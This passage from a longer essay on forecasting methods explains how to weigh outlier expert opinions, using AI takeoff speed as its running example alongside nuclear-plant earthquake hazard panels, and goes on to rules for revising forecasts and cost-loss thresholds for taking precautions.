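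Many experts fail this kind of test. *Expert Elicitation*, by Abigail Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 professional studies were statistically accurate. Reputation is a poor substitute for testing. In a chapter of Sutherland's *Transforming Conservation* (2022), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues review research showing that years of experience, credentials and colleagues' recommendations typically did not correlate with experts' accuracy under uncertainty.

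Whether performance weights beat equal weights depends on the test. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke found that performance weights did better in 32 of 33 studies. But that comparison used the same calibration questions to set the weights and to grade them, which gives performance weights an unfair advantage. Researchers can rarely grade the weights on the real target questions, because the answers usually can't be observed soon. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80% of the calibration questions and graded them on the rest. Performance weights then won in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined accuracy with informativeness. They won on this measure because they gave much narrower ranges; equal weights did somewhat better on statistical accuracy alone.

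Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that the advantage might disappear outside the sample, though he had few studies to work with. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) added 16 newer studies and tested whether experts' scores differed only by luck. They made artificial panels by shuffling the experts' answers at random. If luck explained the differences, the artificial experts' scores should have varied as much as the real experts' scores. They varied much less, which shows that some experts are better than others at this task.

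For the takeoff example, an analyst could test the ten experts on AI questions that will resolve within a year. If the outlier earned 30% of the total weight, the arithmetic mean would become 29.9%. If the outlier failed the test and got no weight, the mean would fall to 2%. However, the weights would be only as good as the calibration questions. Questions about benchmark scores would give more weight to experts who understand the pace of progress, and the previous chapters gave reasons to doubt that this skill carries over to predicting what happens once AI does the research.

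### What earthquake experts do with outliers

Engineers who design nuclear plants need to know how often strong earthquakes will shake a site. Large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that the engineers have to rely on experts, who sometimes disagree by factors of ten or more. When they do, one high estimate can greatly raise the arithmetic mean. If four experts put the yearly chance of severe shaking at 1 in 10,000 and a fifth says 1 in 100, the mean is about 1 in 480, far from any of the five estimates.

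Something similar happened in practice. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) had each studied the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites, and Livermore's estimates were much higher. At the Savannah River site in South Carolina, fewer than 1% of Livermore's 2,750 hazard curves supplied about half of the mean hazard. Much of the disagreement between the two studies came from one person, whom the documents call attenuation expert 5. (Attenuation is the way shaking weakens with distance.)

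The US Department of Energy (DOE) had to decide whether to include expert 5 in its *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992). For one level of shaking, DOE found that Livermore's estimates averaged 2.78 times EPRI's with him and 1.69 times without him. One draft of the guidelines included him, and a reviewer objected, in a comment DOE printed, that this raised the resulting ground motion by 25% to 40%. DOE left him out of its final position, noting that he had since changed his model and that Livermore's preliminary revised estimates were much lower. The revision supports DOE's decision, but other experts had also changed their inputs, and an expert under pressure from colleagues may move toward their views even if he wasn't wrong.

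Cases like this led the US government and the power industry to ask a group of specialists, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), how to combine expert opinions. Its members summarised their advice in Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*. They define an outlier expert by two conditions:

1. The expert's interpretation is far from everyone else's.
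2. The other experts don't think that solid data or reasoning support it.

A careful expert with an outlier view on takeoff meets the first condition but may not meet the second, so the committee's advice about outlier experts doesn't automatically apply.

One earlier panel included a person who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would occur throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weights would give this view 20%. Budnitz and colleagues suggest treating the panel as a sample of the whole field. If even the outlier admits that only one seismologist in a hundred would agree, the view's weight should be 1%. The same reasoning would lower the arithmetic mean in the takeoff example from 11.3% to 2.9% if only one expert in a hundred shared the outlier's model, and raise it to 29.9% if a survey found that 30 in a hundred did. A forecaster therefore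 needs to know how the ten experts were chosen.

The committee also separates arguing for a theory from weighing theories. Proponents present their models and face questions. Evaluators study all the models, give their own probabilities, and then estimate what the wider field would say if it had heard the same discussion. Someone who has spent years building a model of takeoff is a natural proponent, so a forecaster would do well to ask somebody else how likely the model is to be right.

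Later guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts even less emphasis on how many experts hold a view. It says the people who build the final model should cover the full range of technically defensible interpretations and leave out any they consider indefensible, rather than give those a small weight just to include everyone. But it also warns that experts tend to make their ranges too narrow. On this approach, a forecaster should set w to zero, not a polite 1%, if the outlier's model has no defensible basis. Otherwise, w should reflect how good that basis is, even if only one person holds the view.

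### A lone sceptic

The rules should treat an outlier who expects no fast takeoff the same way as one who expects it. Reversing the first example gives nine experts who say 98% and one who says 5%. Each result is 100% minus the original, so the mean of log odds is 96.1% and the arithmetic mean is 88.7%.

Few groups of experts are that confident. In a more realistic case, the sceptic's estimate is much closer to zero than the others' estimates are to 100%. Suppose nine experts say 20% and one says 0.01%.

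| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Median or trimmed mean | 20% |
| Arithmetic mean | 18.0% |
| Mean of log odds | 10.3% |
| Mixture, with a 5% chance that the sceptic's model is right | 19.0% |
| Mixture, with a 20% chance that the sceptic's model is right | 16.0% |

In the original example, a lone believer raised the arithmetic mean from 2% to more than 10%, but a lone sceptic among ten can never lower it by more than a tenth of its value. This asymmetry follows from the arithmetic, though it looks unfair to sceptics. If there is a 5% chance that a fast takeoff is nearly impossible, the forecast still has to account for the other 95% of the probability.

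The mean of log odds gives the sceptic far more influence, and perhaps too much. If the sceptic had said 0.000001% instead of 0.01%, the pooled answer would fall from 10.3% to 4.4%, and an answer of exactly zero would make the pooled answer zero whatever the other nine said. People can't reliably tell such tiny probabilities apart, so the difference between 0.01% and 0.000001% shouldn't more than halve a forecast.

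Before pooling, the forecaster can correct for this with the formula from *Probing the Improbable*, which accounts for the chance that the sceptic's argument is flawed. If there is a 5% chance of a flaw, and a 20% chance of a fast takeoff given a flaw, the sceptic's 0.01% becomes 1.0%. The mean of log odds is then 15.4%, and it would hardly change if the sceptic had started from 0.000001%.

New evidence changes the sceptic's weight just as it changes a believer's. If AI speeds up its own research in a way that was twice as likely under the majority's model as under the sceptic's, the sceptic's weight, w, falls from 5% to 2.6%. The forecast rises only from 19.0% to 19.5%.

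## Reporting, revising and acting on the forecast

If a forecaster publishes only a final number, readers can't see how much of it came from the outlier. A fuller report for the ten experts in the previous chapter might look like the one below, where the 12% is hypothetical and the last two figures come from that chapter.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Will takeoff last months or less? |
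| Expert group | Ten takeoff researchers, with the survey date; nine said 2% and one said 95% |
| Own-reasoning estimate | 12% |
| Chance that the outlier's model is right (w) | 5% |
| All-things-considered estimate | 6.7% |

This forecaster gave the outlier's model an 11% chance of being right based on the arguments alone, which produces the 12% forecast. The forecaster then lowered the 11% to 5% because nine experts know the argument and reject it, which produces the 6.7%. A reader who trusts the outlier more can replace the 5% with 20% and get 20.6%. Someone pooling several people's forecasts should use the 12%, because the 6.7% already counts the nine experts. Readers who have to make decisions need the 6.7% too. Lewis would keep it mostly private because he worried about double counting, but clear labels prevent that.

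The essay *Independent impressions* recommends keeping the two estimates separate, but one reader doubted that anyone can do so for long. Writing down the first estimate before looking at the survey should help.

### When opinion has two peaks

Forecasts of takeoff tend to fall into separate groups, and *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) describes three. On the fast view, AI that has taken over AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, and soon produces technology that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback needs robots and factories as well as software, so the change takes years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt AI's dangers hold the third view, expecting no takeoff at all because they think automating science would speed up progress only modestly.

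Suppose five experts expect takeoff to last 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 months, and five others expect 6, 7, 8, 10 and 12 years. The median is 3.25 years, midway between 6 months and 6 years and far from every expert's answer. The table shows that the median is also unstable.

| Change | Median |
|---|---|
| None | 3.25 years |
| The expert at 8 years switches to 4 months | 5.5 months |
| The expert at 4 months switches to 8 years | 6.5 years |

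If expert forecasts of how long takeoff would last fall into two clusters, the report should give both clusters and the number of experts in each. A government that needs two years to respond would conclude from a median above two years that it has time, even if half the experts think takeoff would be over within six months.

Experts who expect no takeoff have no duration to give, so a survey can easily leave them out. If three more experts hold that view and the survey omits them, the median stays at 3.25 years. Counting their answers as longer than any stated duration raises the median to 7 years.

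### Writing the revision rule in advance

After a surprising result, people on both sides can usually explain why they expected it. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down beforehand which observations would change w, and by how much. This requires the probability of each observation under both models. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, and a forecaster should ask the outlier and a defender of the majority view for theirs. All three observations are for the end of 2027, and w starts at 5%.

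| Observation | If the outlier is right | If the majority is right | w if it happens | w if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator with inside access finds a leading company progressing at four times its old pace | 60% | 15% | 17% | 2.4% |
| Software doublings keep getting shorter while research computing power grows no faster than before | 50% | 10% | 21% | 2.8% |
| AI outperforms a company's best researchers while progress in chips and robotics stays at its old rate | 40% | 20% | 9.5% | 3.8% |

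The first row covers whether the doubling of the pace at Anthropic was a single step. Cotra notes that because ideas get harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace, unless computing power also grows faster. If the pace stays at twice its old level, that would fit the slow view reasonably well, while a second doubling would fit the fast view better.

The second row tests whether researchers need more chips, which Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about. The third comes from Cotra's account of the slow and fast views. On the slow view, automation of physical work should be visible before AI can do everything scientists do, whereas on the fast view AI overtakes scientists while factories have changed little.

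A rule that can only raise the outlier's weight is faulty. The forecaster currently gives the first observation about a 17% chance of happening (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.15). If it happens, w rises to about 17%, and if it doesn't, w falls to about 2.4%. The average of these values, weighted by their chances, is 0.17 × 17% + 0.83 × 2.4%, or about 5%, the current w. If the average were higher, the forecaster should have raised w already.

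The first two observations also overlap. If both happened, multiplying their likelihood ratios, 4 and 5, would raise w to 51%. A forecaster who thinks the two mostly measure the same thing might decide in advance to give the pair a combined ratio of 6, which would raise w to 24%.

The wording of a trigger for revising a forecast can decide whether it is met. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while the company said in its stock-market filing that it might do so imminently. Days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A company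 can satisfy "observes or expects" just by changing its expectations, so a revision rule should rely on observations alone.

The rule should also specify which AI systems count and who measures them. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. But unreleased models make the acceleration much harder to deny. Outsiders can't inspect those models, but METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on evidence Anthropic had redacted. A forecaster can therefore decide beforehand to give less weight to any that did.

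An imprecise measurement justifies only a small change to a forecast. Within weeks of Cotra's January forecast for the year-end time horizon, METR measured a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval contains her entire middle range of 15 to 40 hours, so the measurement alone could not have shown that her forecast was wrong. She learned more from how quickly the time horizon had improved since the previous model.

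Some results fit neither the majority's account nor the outlier's. Take the previous chapter's split, with 88% for the majority's account, 4.8% for the outlier's and 7.2% for any other. Suppose a result had a 1% chance on the majority's account and 4% on the outlier's. A forecaster who compared only those two would raise the outlier's account from 4.8% to about 17%. But if the other accounts gave the result a 20% chance, the outlier's would rise only to 7.6%, and the others together would rise to 57%. When a result is unlikely on both the majority's and the outlier's accounts, the forecaster should look for a new explanation before crediting the one that gave it the higher chance.

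After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate of AI's contribution, and their median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. The date moved later when they also required that AI had contributed much less in May. The remaining simulations were extreme cases in a model that had given such a rapid speed-up very little chance, so the group also looked for faults in the model and published its all-things-considered forecasts separately.

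Regular reviews make it harder for forecasters to revise only when the news is exciting. The AI Futures Project plans quarterly updates, and some of its evidence has gone against its own forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. If that shortfall was half as likely under their model as under the majority's, a forecaster who had given their model a 5% probability should have lowered it to 2.6%.

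Reviews can also pick up early evidence. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Six weeks before Mowshowitz wrote about METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a factor of 1.5 or more in the document accompanying its Opus 5.5 model. A company's estimate of its own progress is weaker evidence than an outside evaluator's, but a written rule could have prompted a smaller revision in September.

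### When a small probability justifies action

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) explains a rule that meteorologists use to decide what to do about a forecast. Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss it would prevent, and p the probability of the event that causes the loss.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

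The precaution costs C either way, while doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when pL > C, or

p > C ÷ L

In Aesop's fable, villagers stop answering a shepherd boy's cries of "wolf" after several false alarms, and then a wolf comes. Roulston and Smith estimate that sending six villagers for an hour costs $60 and that a wolf would kill $600 worth of sheep. The boy should therefore call for help whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his calls might be false alarms.

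Suppose a precaution against a fast takeoff costs $50 million and would prevent $1 billion in losses if one happened. It is worth buying if the probability of a fast takeoff is above 5%. On average it would prevent $20 million in losses at the majority's 2%, which is less than its cost, and $67 million at the forecaster's 6.7%, which is more. Giving the outlier's model only a 5% chance therefore changes the decision, even though the forecaster still thinks a fast takeoff is very unlikely.

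In this example, the precaution is worth buying only if w is above about 3.2%. The starting range for a careful outlier was 2% to 12%, so two reasonable forecasters could disagree about the purchase while agreeing that the outlier is probably wrong. A decision this close to the threshold justifies more work on w. If the precaution cost $1 million, the threshold would be 0.1%, and the majority's 2% would be enough to justify it.

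Public warnings are more complicated, because false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings. In Roulston and Smith's simplest model of this effect, the best threshold for issuing a warning is about 58% when precautions cost very little compared with the loss. The UK Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. The risk of false alarms is a reason to be careful about telling people what to do, but it doesn't justify changing the forecast. Roulston and Smith recommend publishing the probability itself, so that people with different costs and losses can apply their own thresholds.

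### Whether any alarming claim could command resources

The threshold falls as the claimed loss grows. If a stranger says that a $1 million payment would prevent a loss of $1 quadrillion, the threshold is one in a billion, and hardly anyone can be that sure the stranger is wrong. If the rule requires payment in such cases, anyone could obtain resources by inventing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging.

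The first reply is that a careful outlier view on takeoff starts at a few per cent because it rests on an argument that people can examine, while a crank's claim gets far less. A low probability isn't enough to dismiss the crank's claim, since the crank can offset it by naming a bigger loss. The crank also needs evidence that the loss would be that large and that the precaution would prevent it. The rule is useful at 5%, where a forecaster can tell 2% from 7%, but it gives little guidance at one in a billion, because estimates of such tiny probabilities are too unreliable.

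Forecasters should also consider opposing outlier views. Suppose the precaution is a law that slows AI development, and another careful outlier argues that the law would leave people without AI they need to deal with some other disaster. If that argument has a 5% chance of being right and the loss would be $600 million, it adds $30 million to the law's average cost. That brings the average cost to $80 million, more than the $67 million the law prevents, so the forecaster should oppose it. Similarly, a stranger's threat may be no more credible than the opposite threat, that paying will cause the disaster.

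Precautions can also do harm even when nobody predicts a rival disaster, as past false alarms show, and they draw on a limited budget. A government that hears thirty warnings as good as this one would need $1.5 billion to act on all of them. If it has $500 million, passing the threshold isn't enough to justify funding a precaution, and the government should compare how much loss each one prevents per dollar.

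It is often better to investigate before acting. Jewson, Scher and Messori, in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, extend the cost-loss rule to the choice between acting now and waiting for better information. The first observation in the revision table shows how much waiting might save. If the observation happens, the probability of a fast takeoff rises to about 18%, and the forecaster buys the $50 million precaution. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 4.2%, and doing nothing costs about $42 million on average. Averaged over both outcomes, waiting costs about $44 million, roughly $6 million less than acting at once.

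However, waiting costs more than it saves if it raises the chance of the $1 billion loss by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Someone who expects takeoff within a year could reasonably object to a two-year inquiry, so the inquiry needs a deadline.

METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic is a good example of a cheap investigation. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for such work. During the study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow the improvement of its models. A slowdown would cost vastly more than a study like METR's, and inspections at other companies could help governments decide whether slowing down is worth the cost.

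### The cost of rounding down to zero

Some people worry more about the opposite mistake of treating a small chance as zero. A planner who does this with every 5% chance will usually be right about each one. But if twenty careful outliers on unrelated subjects each have a 5% chance of being right, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of them is.

Suppose each of the twenty outliers' warnings calls for a $50 million precaution like the one above. Buying all twenty costs $1 billion and prevents about $1.3 billion in losses on average. But about nineteen will turn out to have been unnecessary, so an auditor who counts false alarms may call the policy a failure. Roulston and Smith cite insurance research that found people are unwilling to protect themselves against improbable disasters even when the losses could be enormous.

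Researchers can make the same mistake collectively, as in Kitcher's example where everyone picks the favoured method. A reader of *Independent impressions* argued that if everyone acts on much the same all-things-considered estimate, too many people may prepare for the most likely future. The author replied that a community can share one estimate and still spread its efforts across several possibilities. Somebody then has to track who is working on what, because people choosing separately won't know if they have all left out a fast takeoff.
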